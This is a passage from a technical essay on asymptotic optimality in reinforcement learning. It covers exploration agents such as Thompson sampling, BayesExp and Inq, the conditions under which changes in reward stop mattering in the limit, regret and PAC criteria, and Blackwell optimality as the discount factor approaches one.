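For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class with probability 1. The agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments. At each step, it takes the first environment on the list that fits its whole history as its model and acts optimally for that model. But at each step n, it also has a 1/n probability of starting a burst of exploration that lasts about log n steps, during which it chooses between its two actions with equal probability.

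The agent changes its model only finitely many times. Once an environment conflicts with the history, it always will, so the agent only moves down the list. It cannot move past the true environment, which always fits the history. The final model may still be false, as long as nothing the agent sees conflicts with it.

Suppose that acting on this final model falls short of the best policy by some fixed amount on average. Then the gap exceeds some fixed size at a substantial fraction of steps, and with probability 1 infinitely many bursts begin at such steps. At each of these steps, taking the truly best actions for one effective horizon would contradict the model, because otherwise acting on the model would do nearly as well as the best policy. Under geometric discounting this horizon is a fixed number of steps, h, while the bursts keep getting longer. Once they are long enough, the coin tosses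 in each burst match the best actions with probability at least 2^−(h+1). Over infinitely many bursts this happens at least once with probability 1, and the model then conflicts with the history, which contradicts the assumption that it was final.

The bursts of exploration must also be rare enough not to lower the average. With natural logarithms, the agent explores for roughly a hundred of its first million steps, and the fraction of steps spent exploring goes to zero.

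The proof does not guarantee fast learning. With γ = 0.9, the 90% horizon is 22 steps, and a burst matches a particular sequence of 22 actions about once in four million attempts. The agent starts only about 14 bursts in its first million steps, and the number of bursts grows logarithmically with time, so the number of steps needed for four million bursts has about 1.8 million digits. The class includes environments in which only one such sequence is informative, though these are an extreme case.

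Lattimore and Hutter expect the construction to work, with longer bursts, for horizons that grow no faster than logarithmically. They say the bursts are necessary because an agent that explored only in isolated steps could miss a reward that takes a long run of actions to reach, as in the up/down proof.

### Agents for random environments

Later agents have guarantees in environments that involve chance. The three best known are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior probability for every environment in a countable class, such as all those with computable probabilities, and updates these probabilities as it observes. With probability 1, the true environment's probability stays above some positive number. But Laurent Orseau showed that an agent that simply maximises expected reward under its beliefs may stop exploring too soon to become optimal. Adding single random actions is not enough either.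 In the 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that explores with probability 1/t may miss features of the environment that are visible only once every 2ᵗ steps.

Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class of environments, however fast the horizon grows. Because the agent keeps drawing the true environment, it learns what the best policy yields. If another environment wrongly implies that a better yield is possible, the agent tests this whenever it draws that environment. The result covers the weights 1/(k(k+1)), under which weak optimality is impossible for deterministic policies. The bandit agent with random blocks suggests how this can happen.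 An agent can explore infinitely often, each time for as long as its whole past, and still be optimal in mean if the probability of starting such a stretch goes to zero.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and taking the other action twice in a row gives no reward. In an alternative environment numbered k, taking that second action twice leads to a higher reward from step k on. The agent can never rule out every alternative, because those with high numbers have so far behaved exactly like the true environment. It therefore keeps sampling one and trying the second action. After taking it once, the agent would do best to switch back, but it acts as if the sampled environment were the true one for a full horizon, so it takes the action again. At the moment when it should switch back, the gap between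 its value and the optimal value is at least γ(1−γ)/2, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9, and this happens infinitely often with probability 1.

The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues describes Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal. It cites a proof by Leike and colleagues, who explicitly left open whether Thompson sampling has this property.

BayesExp explores only when the expected information gain, meaning how far it expects exploring to shift its beliefs, exceeds a threshold. It then spends about one horizon on the most informative actions. Otherwise it maximises expected reward. The threshold falls towards zero, but if the prior has finite entropy, the total information available is finite, so exploration phases become rarer. BayesExp is weakly optimal in random environments if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. This condition holds for geometric weights and e^(−√k)/√k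 but not for 1/(k(k+1)). *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) also combines a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one, and derives bounds on sample complexity, the amount of experience an agent needs before it acts nearly optimally.

BayesExp learns what every course of action leads to, while Thompson sampling tests only those that would be optimal in some environment it still considers possible. Asymptotic optimality does not require full knowledge of the environment. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) defines a measure of exploration that, unlike information gain, takes rewards into account, and derives from it a necessary and sufficient criterion for asymptotic optimality.

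### How a random policy can be strongly optimal

In 2016 it was still unknown whether a random policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that one can if the horizon stays below a fixed bound at every age, as it does under geometric discounting. Their agent, Inq, is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities. These include all the deterministic computable environments, and Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all of them.

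The two theorems are compatible because Lattimore and Hutter's covers only deterministic policies. In the up/down proof, a deterministic agent has to stop making runs of three downs altogether to avoid large gaps, but a random policy can keep making them. For example, an agent could press down at each step t with probability t^(−1/3), independently of its other choices. This probability falls from 0.1 at step 1,000 to 0.01 at step 1,000,000 and goes to zero, so the gap in the original environment does too. But the probability of three downs in a row is about 1/t, and these probabilities have an infinite sum, so such runs occur infinitely often with probability 1. The agent would therefore discover the hidden reward in the changed environment and could then switch to pressing down.

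The agent must make a new random choice at each step of the run. If it committed to three downs at once, its gap would be large as soon as it decided, as happens with Thompson sampling.

Inq applies this idea to runs of every length. For each length m, it works out the m-step plan, or "expedition", that it expects to be most informative. At each step it continues an expedition of length m with probability equal to the smaller of 1/(m²(m+1)) and a constant times the expected information gain. The first term keeps the total probability of exploring at or below one. Completing the expedition takes m separate choices to continue, so if each has probability ρ, Inq completes it with probability ρᵐ. The information it can expect from attempts at this expedition is therefore at least proportional to ρᵐ⁺¹. Only a finite amount of information is available, so ρ must go to zero. But ρ is small only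 when even the most informative expedition would teach the agent little, which means its predictions for every plan of that length are nearly correct. In the limit, Inq chooses almost optimally and almost never explores.

This argument depends on the bounded horizon. Cohen and colleagues show that the agent's errors about the next k steps go to zero for each fixed k, but they may not go to zero if k grows with the agent's age. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon is strongly optimal in all computable environments.

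Strong optimality does not depend only on the actions an agent takes, as a simple change to Inq shows. Suppose we draw all of Inq's random numbers in advance and write them into the policy. The new policy is deterministic and takes the same actions and receives the same rewards in every environment, but Lattimore and Hutter's theorem now applies to it, so it is not strongly optimal. Its value drops before each exploratory step because the policy now makes that step certain. An observer cannot tell the two agents apart from their actions alone, and would also need to know how likely each agent was to act otherwise.

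The following table lists the conditions for each result.

| Result | Environments | Discount sequences | Kind of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible for deterministic policies | Deterministic, computable | Any computable sequence | Strong |
| Impossible for computable policies | Deterministic, computable | Any sequence | Weak |
| Impossible for deterministic policies | Deterministic, computable | 1/(k(k+1)) | Weak |
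| Achieved by bursts of exploration | Deterministic, computable | Geometric | Weak |
| Achieved by Thompson sampling | Any countable class | Any sequence | In mean |
| Achieved by BayesExp | Countable classes with chance | Horizon grows more slowly than age | Weak |
| Achieved by Inq | All with computable probabilities | Bounded horizon | Strong |

Neither Inq nor the agent with bursts is computable for these full classes, though a version of Inq would be for smaller ones. Cohen and colleagues tested approximations of three Bayesian agents, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, on square grids in which one cell dispensed a reward with probability 0.75. They averaged results over 50 simulations, using a discount factor of 0.99 and a planning horizon of 6 steps. On a 10 × 10 grid the agents performed about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid Inq and BayesExp performed similarly, despite Inq's stronger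 guarantee, and both beat Thompson sampling, probably because it often sampled a hypothesis that placed the dispenser beyond its planning horizon and then moved at random.

### Agents that never stop learning

One may object that convergence is the wrong requirement. Abel and Precup (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, contrast the standard view, on which an agent tries to identify a good policy efficiently, with problems in which the best agents never stop learning. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) restates their definitions, which describe every agent as switching between base behaviours from a chosen set according to some learning rule. An agent stops learning if it eventually adopts one base behaviour permanently, which a continual learning agent never does.

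An agent has two buttons, one that pays 1 and one that pays 0. At each step they swap roles with probability 1/100, without warning. The best rule is to keep pressing a button while it pays and switch when it stops, which earns 0.99 per step on average. An agent that settles on one button earns about 1/2 per step in the long run, so it is not even weakly optimal. Asymptotic optimality here requires the agent to keep adapting. The optimal value assumes knowledge of the probability of a swap but not of when swaps will happen, so an agent can match it without ever predicting a swap.

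The best agent never stops learning if the base behaviours are "always press the left button" and "always press the right button", but the same agent has settled on one behaviour if the list also includes "switch when a button stops giving reward". Whether it counts as a continual learner therefore depends on which behaviours are treated as basic, although the gap in value is the same either way. The value of a policy can converge even if its actions never settle into a pattern. Cohen and colleagues designed Inq with such cases in mind, and give the example of a chatbot whose conversation never returns to an earlier state.

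The objection is stronger when no available agent can close the gap. Abel and Precup ask which agents are best, and the best in a limited set may fall well short of the best possible policy. For each computable policy, there is an environment in which that policy earns nothing while another earns 1 at every step. If every agent in the set has a gap that stays above zero, none is asymptotically optimal, and the standard does not distinguish between them, even if those that keep learning do much better than the rest. One could compare their long-run average gaps instead, but that is a different criterion.

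Even when an agent's value converges to the optimal value, this does not fully determine its behaviour. At the blue and red buttons, an agent could alternate between the colours forever, choose by tossing a coin, or press red only on prime-numbered steps. Its gap is at most 1/t in each case, so it is strongly asymptotically optimal in that environment, as are the agents that settle on blue or on red.

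## Which changes in reward stop mattering in the limit

In the example with the blue and red buttons, every policy is asymptotically optimal, even though red always pays more. The same would be true if red paid exactly 1/2, so its extra 1/t doesn't affect which policies are asymptotically optimal. Two reward functions are asymptotically equivalent if they have exactly the same asymptotically optimal policies. This equivalence can depend on the class of environments, the discount sequence and the kind of convergence.

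Comparing two reward functions requires holding the policy fixed and changing only the rewards. An agent that observed its rewards might behave differently when they changed, so policies in this section respond only to actions and observations. In the button example, the agent still sees the original payments, and only the reward assigned to them changes.

### Changes that shrink to zero

Let r and r′ be two reward functions that differ by at most d(t) at step t, whatever the history, and suppose that d(t) goes to zero. Write D(t) for the largest of d(t), d(t+1), d(t+2) and so on, which then also goes to zero. The following argument uses only the definitions and works for every discount sequence:

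1. From step t on, the two reward functions never differ by more than D(t). A policy's normalised value is a weighted average of expected rewards, so replacing r with r′ changes it by at most D(t).
2. The best normalised value also changes by at most D(t). Every policy's value under r′ is at most D(t) above its value under r, and so at most D(t) above the best value under r. The same holds with r and r′ exchanged.
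3. The gap is the best value minus the policy's own, so it changes by at most 2D(t).

Since 2D(t) goes to zero, the gap goes to zero under r′ if and only if it does under r. The same is true of the average gap and the expected gap, so the two reward functions are asymptotically equivalent in the strong sense, in the weak sense and in mean. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* has a similar bound for when the policy or the environment changes and the rewards stay the same. The value then changes by at most the largest change in the probability of any event.

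The factor 2 is necessary. Suppose both buttons are worth 1/2, and a change raises red by 0.01 and lowers blue by 0.01. The gap of an agent that always presses blue then rises from 0 to 0.02, twice the largest change in any reward.

With the original buttons, lowering red's reward from 1/2 + 1/t to 1/2 is a change of 1/t from step 2 on, so no agent's gap changes by more than 2/t. Lowering it further, to 1/2 − 1/t, is a change of 2/t, which also goes to zero. The original reward function favours red at every step and this last one favours blue at every step, yet they are asymptotically equivalent. A designer who gave the agent the wrong one could not discover the mistake by checking whether the agent is optimal in the limit.

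The result also covers any change to the rewards at a finite number of steps, since d(t) is then zero from some step on. For example, reversing every reward during the first million steps does not change which policies are asymptotically optimal.

However, d(t) must limit the change after every possible history. Suppose both buttons are worth 1/2, and a new reward function gives 1 for the first red press and is otherwise the same. At most one reward changes on any single history, but an agent that has never pressed red could collect the bonus at the next step, however late, so d(t) is 1/2 at every step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always presses blue has no gap under the old reward function but a gap of 0.05 at every step under the new one.

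### Differences that persist

Suppose instead that red is worth 1/2 + 0.001 at every step. Normalised value is a weighted average of rewards, so always pressing red has a value of 0.501 and always pressing blue has a value of 0.5. An agent that settles on blue therefore has a gap of 0.001 at every later step, under every discount sequence. Its average gap also tends to 0.001, so it is not asymptotically optimal in any of the three senses. The same calculation works for any positive number in place of 0.001, so any lasting advantage of one button over the other matters, however small.

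A change in reward matters in the limit only if it makes a lasting difference between the agent's options. Adding the same amount to every option's reward leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and this amount can vary from step to step as long as it depends only on the step number. One can therefore subtract any such common amount from a change before checking whether the rest goes to zero.

A difference in reward also has to fall on steps with nonzero weight to matter. If a discount sequence gives zero weight to every odd step, changes at odd steps never affect the normalised value, however large they are. Leike and colleagues exclude zero weights from their theorem about regret because an agent could lose a great deal of reward at such steps and still count as optimal.

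Some lasting changes in reward matter in one environment but not in another. With only a red and a blue button, raising red's advantage from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles every agent's gap, which doesn't affect whether the gap goes to zero. If there is also a green button that is always worth 0.5015, an agent that settles on green is optimal when red is worth 0.501 but has a permanent gap of 0.0005 when red is worth 0.502. Two reward functions can therefore be equivalent in one class of environments but not in a larger one.

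A criterion with a fixed tolerance does allow small lasting losses. The PAC ("probably approximately correct") criterion requires that, with high probability, the gap exceeds a tolerance ε only a limited number of times. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, point out that an agent acting in separate episodes can meet this criterion even if its gap is above ε/2 in every episode. Many algorithms designed for the criterion behave like this because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best.

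Such a tolerance does not sort reward functions into clear groups. With ε = 0.002, an agent may settle on blue if red is worth 0.501 or 0.502, but not if it is worth 0.503. Whether a 0.001 rise in red's reward matters therefore depends on the starting point, and several rises that are harmless individually can together disqualify the agent. Changes that go to zero don't have this problem, because the sum of any finite number of them also goes to zero.

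### What noise hides

If rewards are random, a small lasting difference can take a long time to detect. Suppose each press gives 1 or 0. The agent knows that blue gives 1 with probability 1/2, but it does not know that red gives 1 with probability 1/2 + d. After n presses of red, the average reward has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), which falls to half of d when n = 1/d². That takes 100 presses for d = 0.1 and a million for d = 0.001. But the gap depends on expected rewards, so an agent that settles on blue still has a gap of d at every step, even when d is hard to detect.

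An agent that stops testing red too early risks this permanent gap. Dann and colleagues consider all bandits with two levers that give rewards of 0 or 1. They argue that an agent's expected regret can grow more slowly than time in every such bandit only if it pulls each lever infinitely often with probability 1. If the agent might pull a lever only finitely many times, there is another bandit in which that lever is better and the agent has a positive probability of never finding out.

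Noise can also make a vanishing difference impossible to detect with certainty, even from an infinite record. Suppose that from step 3 on, red gives 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/t. An agent presses red at every step, and an observer tries to tell from the results whether red is better than blue. The observer adds up the results, giving each a weight of 1/t because later results carry less information. After infinitely many presses, the expected total is only about 1.3 standard deviations higher than if red were no better than blue (2√(1/3² + 1/4² + 1/5² + …)). No other analysis of the record could settle the question with certainty either. If red's advantage and the weights are instead 1/√t, starting at step 4, the sum under the root is 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + …, which is infinite, so the evidence eventually becomes conclusive. An agent can be asymptotically optimal without learning whether red is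 better in either case, because both advantages go to zero.

### Large changes at rare steps

A change that doesn't shrink can also be negligible if it occurs rarely enough. Suppose each button is worth 1/2, and a new reward function makes red worth 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that always presses blue had no gap before the change and now has a gap of 1/2 at each of these steps.

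Like the bandit agent that pulled the bad lever on this schedule, this agent is not strongly optimal under geometric discounting. With γ = 0.9, its gap at each power of two is at least 0.05. But a missed reward adds only 0.05 × 0.9ʰ to the gap h steps earlier, and at most 0.5 to all the gaps combined. The first million steps include 20 powers of two, so the gaps over those steps sum to less than 10, for an average below 0.00001. The average goes to zero as the number of steps grows, so the agent is still weakly optimal.

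The same reasoning applies to every change in reward whose average size goes to zero. Under geometric discounting, a reward change of size d(k) at step k changes the value at an earlier step t by at most (1−γ)γᵏ⁻ᵗ × d(k), and these value changes sum to at most d(k) over all t up to k. The total change in value over the first n steps is therefore at most d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n), plus at most γ/(1−γ) from reward changes after step n. Both parts go to zero when divided by n. The same bound holds for the change in the best value, so the two reward functions are asymptotically equivalent in the weak sense.

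Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the changes at powers of two do not affect strong optimality either. If s is the next power of two at or after step t, the missed reward at s contributes 1/2 × t/(s(s+1)) to the gap at t, and each later power of two contributes about a quarter as much as the one before. The gap is therefore below 2/(3t), which tends to zero. At step 1,024 it is about 0.00065, compared with 0.05 under geometric discounting.

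Hutter's comparison of average reward with discounted value explains this difference. His theorem applies to the sizes d(1), d(2), d(3), … if we treat them as rewards. When their average goes to zero, the weights never increase, and the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the theorem implies that the normalised discounted sum of the sizes from step t on also goes to zero. No agent's gap changes by more than twice that sum, so no such change in reward affects whether an agent is strongly optimal. For all other non-increasing weights, his counterexamples show that some changes whose average size goes to zero do affect it.

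The weights e^(−√k)/√k fall between these cases. Step t has about 1/(2√t) of the weight remaining at that point, so changes at isolated powers of two are negligible. But the result is different if red is worth more for a run of 2√t steps starting at every step t that is a power of two. The run starting at step 1,024 lasts 64 steps, and the run starting at step 1,048,576 lasts 2,048. Each run has about 63% of the weight remaining when it starts, so an agent that always presses blue is not strongly optimal, even though the runs take up a vanishing fraction of all steps.

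With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), strong and weak optimality are also equivalent for an agent that always presses blue. A missed reward of size d(k) at step k adds d(k) × t/(k(k+1)) to the gap at each step t up to k. Because 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k+1)/2, these additions total d(k)/2. If the agent's average gap goes to zero, so does the average size of the missed rewards, and by Hutter's theorem the gap itself then goes to zero.

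Lattimore and Hutter mention a stricter version of weak optimality, in which the number of serious errors in the first n steps must grow more slowly than log n, not just more slowly than n. Under geometric discounting, this version would not allow an agent to miss a fixed reward at every power of two, because there are about log₂ n powers of two up to n. It would allow misses at steps 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, with only five in the first million steps.

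### Small differences with large totals

A shortfall in reward that vanishes in the limit can still add up to a large loss. If an agent falls short by 1/√t at each step t, it loses about 2,000 in the first million steps, or 0.002 per step on average. A permanent shortfall of 0.001 per step loses only 1,000 over the same period, and its total does not exceed the other until about step 4,000,000. For someone who plans to run the agent for a million steps, the shortfall that doesn't affect asymptotic optimality therefore matters more.

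An agent's regret after n steps is the best possible expected total reward minus the agent's own, without discounting. Suppose we require regret to grow more slowly than some increasing function f(n), so that regret divided by f(n) goes to zero. Let S(n) = d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n), where d(k) is the size of the change in reward at step k. The change alters any policy's expected total reward by at most S(n), and the best possible total by at most S(n), so it alters regret by at most 2S(n). If S(n)/f(n) goes to zero, exactly the same policies meet the requirement before and after the change.

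Conversely, suppose that S(n)/f(n) does not go to zero. Let both buttons be worth 0 at first, and then raise red's reward at each step t by d(t). An agent that always presses blue has no regret before the change and a regret of S(n) after it, so it meets the requirement only before. The requirement therefore ignores changes of size d(t) in every environment exactly when their sum grows more slowly than f(n). A stricter requirement, with a slower-growing f, ignores fewer changes and so defines the reward function more finely:

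| Size of the change at step t | Total after n steps | f(n) = n | f(n) = √n | f(n) = ln n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | below 1.65 | negligible | negligible | negligible |
| 1/t | about ln n | negligible | negligible | matters |
| 1/2 at powers of two, otherwise 0 | about 0.72 ln n | negligible | negligible | matters |
| 1/√t | about 2√n | negligible | matters | matters |
| 0.001 | 0.001n | matters | matters | matters |

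A learning agent cannot meet such a requirement if it is too strict. Dann and colleagues' argument about bandits shows that an agent whose regret grows slowly in every two-lever bandit must pull the worse lever infinitely often. Each of these pulls loses a fixed amount of reward on average, so the agent's expected regret grows without bound. Any requirement that the agent meets must therefore use a function f that also grows without bound, which means it ignores every change in reward with a finite total, such as a change of 1/t² at each time t.

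Regret criteria and strong optimality are insensitive to different changes in reward. Dann and colleagues note that regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones, such as rare serious complications and frequent minor side effects of a medical treatment. They prove that for any regret bound that grows without limit, some algorithm meets the bound on some problem and still makes infinitely many mistakes above a fixed size. Strong optimality under geometric discounting rules out infinitely many such mistakes, but it allows a shortfall of 1/√t, which the requirement with f(n) = √n rules out.

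The two kinds of criterion are easier to relate when f(n) = n. Leike and colleagues prove that the regret of an agent that is optimal in mean grows more slowly than n if the agent can recover from its mistakes, the weights are positive and decreasing, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon grows in proportion to age, the theorem can fail because the agent may infinitely often spend a constant fraction of its current horizon exploring.

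Dann and colleagues propose a criterion called Uniform-PAC, which is stricter than strong optimality about both slow and rare losses. It requires that, with high probability, the number of episodes with a gap above ε is at most a polynomial in 1/ε, for all ε at once. Suppose each button press is an episode and the agent always presses blue. If red is worth 1/t more at step t, the gap exceeds 0.01 at about 100 steps, and if red is worth 1/√t more, at about 10,000 steps. These counts grow as 1/ε and 1/ε², so both differences are negligible under the criterion. If red is worth 1/ln t more from step 8 on, the gap exceeds 0.01 at more than 10⁴³ steps. This count grows as e^(1/ε), which is faster than any polynomial, so the difference matters even though it goes to zero. Large changes at powers of two also matter, because they produce infinitely many large gaps. Dann and colleagues give an algorithm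 that meets the criterion for episodes of fixed length with finitely many states and actions.

Uniform-PAC limits how many large gaps there are but not when they occur. As *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, an algorithm that meets this criterion could still use a very bad policy at a very late step. A fixed limit on the gap at each step would prevent this, but that limit would be a tolerance, so, as with the PAC criterion, whether a small change in reward mattered would depend on how close the agent's gap already was to the limit.

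## Discount factors that approach one

The results so far follow one agent as time grows. The second limit instead takes the discount factor γ towards one, which gives a family of agents, one for each value of γ. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe a case in which γ has a physical meaning, as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, whatever the agent does. The agent's expected total reward before the interaction ends then equals its expected discounted sum of rewards. Its expected lifetime is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999, so the agents in the family have longer expected lifetimes as γ approaches one.

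The classical theory of this limit covers finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and actions, and in which the current state and action alone determine the expected reward and the probability of each next state. A blue button that always gives a reward of 1/2 and a grey one that always gives 0 form such a process, with a single state. The red button that gives 1/2 + 1/t at step t does not fit, because its reward depends on the step number. Under a stationary policy, the agent chooses its action in the same way each time it reaches a given state.

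### Gain and bias

An agent goes through a two-step cycle again and again. At the start of each cycle it picks the early plan, which pays 1 and then 0, or the late plan, which pays 0 and then 1.05. (Dividing every payment by 1.05 would bring the rewards between 0 and 1 and change nothing else.)

If the agent always picks the early plan, its discounted sum is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, or 1/(1−γ²). If it always picks the late plan, the sum is 1.05γ/(1−γ²). The late plan is better exactly when 1.05γ > 1, or γ > 0.952. With γ = 0.9 the early plan is optimal, although it averages 0.5 per step and the late plan averages 0.525. An agent with γ = 0.9 that always picks the late plan earns the highest possible average but is not even weakly asymptotically optimal, because its normalised value is 0.029 below the best at the start of every cycle.

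The reversal comes from two separate quantities in the discounted sum. For every stationary policy in a finite process,

discounted sum = gain/(1−γ) + bias + terms that go to zero as γ → 1

The gain is the policy's long-run average reward. The bias is the finite advantage left after subtracting the gain from every reward. Subtracting the gain of 0.5 from the early plan's rewards leaves 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and so on. The running total alternates between 0.5 and 0, and its average, 0.25, is the bias.

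| Plan | Gain | Bias | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.26 | 50.25 |
| Late: 0, 1.05, 0, 1.05, … | 0.525 | −0.2625 | 4.97 | 52.24 |

For γ = 0.99, the first two terms give 50.25 and 52.2375, both within 0.002 of the exact sums. The late plan starts about 0.51 behind and gains 0.025 per step, so it is better only if the agent's expected lifetime is about 20 steps or more.

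Dewanto and Gallagher trace the expansion to David Blackwell, who published it in 1962. Multiplying the expansion by 1 − γ gives the normalised value, which therefore converges to the gain. In Hutter's comparison under fixed weights, the average reward and the normalised value could fail to converge together, but this can't happen for stationary policies in finite processes as γ goes to one.

The expansion yields three standards, each stricter than the one before:

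- A policy is average optimal if no other policy has a higher gain from any state.
- It is bias optimal if it is average optimal and no other average-optimal policy has a higher bias from any state.
- It is Blackwell optimal, as before, if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to one.

An agent that presses grey for a million steps and then blue forever is average optimal. Its gain is 1/2, the same as for an agent that presses blue from the start, but its bias is lower by 500,000, so it is not bias optimal. Blackwell optimality can also distinguish between options with the same gain and bias. If one option gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives it one step later, with no other rewards in either case, both have gain 0 and bias 1. Their discounted sums are 1 and γ, so the first option is better at every discount factor below one, and only the first is Blackwell optimal.

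Veinott defined a series of criteria between these standards in 1969. His criterion of order k divides the difference between two discounted sums by (1−γ)ᵏ before taking the limit. Order −1 is average optimality, order 0 is bias optimality, and each higher order accounts for one more term of the expansion. In the example with 1 now or 1 at the next step, order 1 is enough to tell the options apart, since (1 − γ)/(1 − γ) = 1. Dewanto and Gallagher report Veinott's result that for a process with s states, order s is equivalent to Blackwell optimality. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) lowers this to an order proportional to √(s(1 + log W)) when the rewards are integers with absolute value at most W.

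### How close to one is close enough

In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) ask when a discounted problem has the same solution as the limit where the discount factor approaches one. They define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones, and prove that every finite MDP has one.

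The proof starts from the linear equations, one for each state, that a stationary policy's discounted sums satisfy. Solving them gives each sum as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two such ratios is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values. A finite process has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and for each discount factor, at least one of them is optimal. So there is a discount factor below one beyond which the ranking of these policies never changes.

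Knowing where a particular policy becomes optimal for good is not enough, as one of their examples demonstrates. An agent chooses once between three sequences of rewards, with nothing afterwards. (The rewards here can be negative or exceed 1.)

- The first is 1, with discounted sum 1.
- The second is 0, 6, −8, with discounted sum 6γ − 8γ².
- The third is 0, 8/3, −16/9, with discounted sum (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

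The second sum is above 1 only for γ between 1/4 and 1/2. The third never exceeds 1 but reaches it at γ = 3/4. The first option is therefore optimal at every discount factor from 1/2 on and is the only Blackwell-optimal one. But solving the problem at γ = 3/4 may yield the third option, which is just as good as the first at that value and worse at every other. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, even though the Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal from 1/2 on. Grand-Clément and Petrik remark that earlier work often overlooked this distinction. They also construct, for any list of an even number of discount factors, a process with only two policies whose ranking reverses at each value in the list. Getting the same policy at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 therefore doesn't prove that it is optimal in the limit.

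Their paper gives an explicit bound on the threshold in terms of the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of all rewards and probabilities. The two polynomials in the proof lead to a third with whole-number coefficients, which is zero at both the exchange point and γ = 1. A result from number theory gives a minimum distance between two different zeros of such a polynomial. For the early and late plans, which need three states and payments in twentieths, the bound guarantees only that the threshold is at least about 10⁻⁶² below one, while the true threshold is 0.952.

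*Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) narrows the earlier bounds, reducing the exponent by a factor at least proportional to the number of states. Allamigeon and colleagues improve on this result.

Both *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* and Allamigeon and colleagues treat games between two players, which include the single agent as a special case. No proof can remove the problem entirely, because some thresholds are extremely close to one. Allamigeon and colleagues describe earlier constructions with random transitions in which 1/(1−γ) at the threshold is on the order of 2^(s/3) for s states. With 90 states, that is an expected lifetime of about a billion steps. In the known examples of deterministic processes, 1/(1−γ) at the threshold grows more slowly, but still faster than any power of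 s.

A designer who picks γ = 0.99 or 0.999 by convention has no general guarantee of getting a policy with the best long-run average. A discount factor above the proven bound gives that guarantee, but it makes solution methods whose running time grows with 1/(1−γ) too slow to use. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that linear programming avoids this problem because its running time grows only with the number of digits needed to write γ.

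### The order of the limits

The bounds depend on the size and denominator of the rewards as well as the number of states. A second example explains why they must. An agent chooses once between a reward of 1 now, with nothing afterwards, and a reward of 0 now, with e at every later step. The first option has a discounted sum of 1 and the second has eγ/(1−γ). The second is better when eγ > 1 − γ, or

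γ > 1/(1 + e)

This threshold is 0.990 for e = 0.01, 0.999 for e = 0.001 and 0.999999 for e = 0.000001. The number of states is the same each time, so no bound on the threshold could depend on that number alone. Allamigeon and colleagues use the interest rate (1−γ)/γ in place of the discount factor. The second option is better when e exceeds this rate, as in a choice between a lump sum and a perpetual income.

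Whether a small e can be neglected depends on whether e goes to zero or γ goes to one first. If γ is fixed at 0.99, the later rewards are worth 99e in total, so the agent takes the immediate reward of 1 once e drops below about 0.0101. If e is instead fixed at 0.001, the agent prefers the later rewards once γ exceeds about 0.999, and their total value grows without bound as γ approaches one.

If e and 1 − γ shrink together, the agent's choice depends on their ratio. With e = 2(1−γ), the later rewards are worth 2γ, which approaches 2, so the agent waits. With e = (1−γ)/2, they are worth γ/2, so the agent takes the reward of 1. Whether a difference in reward is negligible therefore depends on its size relative to 1 − γ.

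The limit can also fail to pick out any policy when there are infinitely many options. The earlier agent, which can collect a one-off reward of t/(t+1) at any step t or wait, is an example. Waiting from step t to step t + 1 is worthwhile if t + 1 is less than 1/√(1−γ), so the best step to collect is 3 for γ = 0.9, 31 for γ = 0.999 and 316 for γ = 0.99999. Each plan to collect at a particular step is worse than a later plan once γ is high enough, so none is Blackwell optimal. As γ approaches one, the best plans approach the policy of waiting for ever, which earns nothing.

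### A ranked list in place of one number

One way to extend a utility function to the limit is to take the limit of the normalised value as γ approaches one. The result is an ordinary utility function, but a coarse one, because it depends only on the gain (the long-run average reward). Any finite total multiplied by 1 − γ goes to zero, so an agent that loses a million units of reward before settling down has the same limiting value as one that loses nothing.

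The alternative is to take the limit of the ranking. One lottery counts as better than another if its expected discounted sum is higher for every γ close enough to one. This keeps the million units, since they decide between policies with equal gains. It has a cost, though, which three outcomes are enough to bring out:

- L: nothing at step 1, then 1 at every later step.
- M: 1 at step 1, then nothing.
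- N: nothing at any step.

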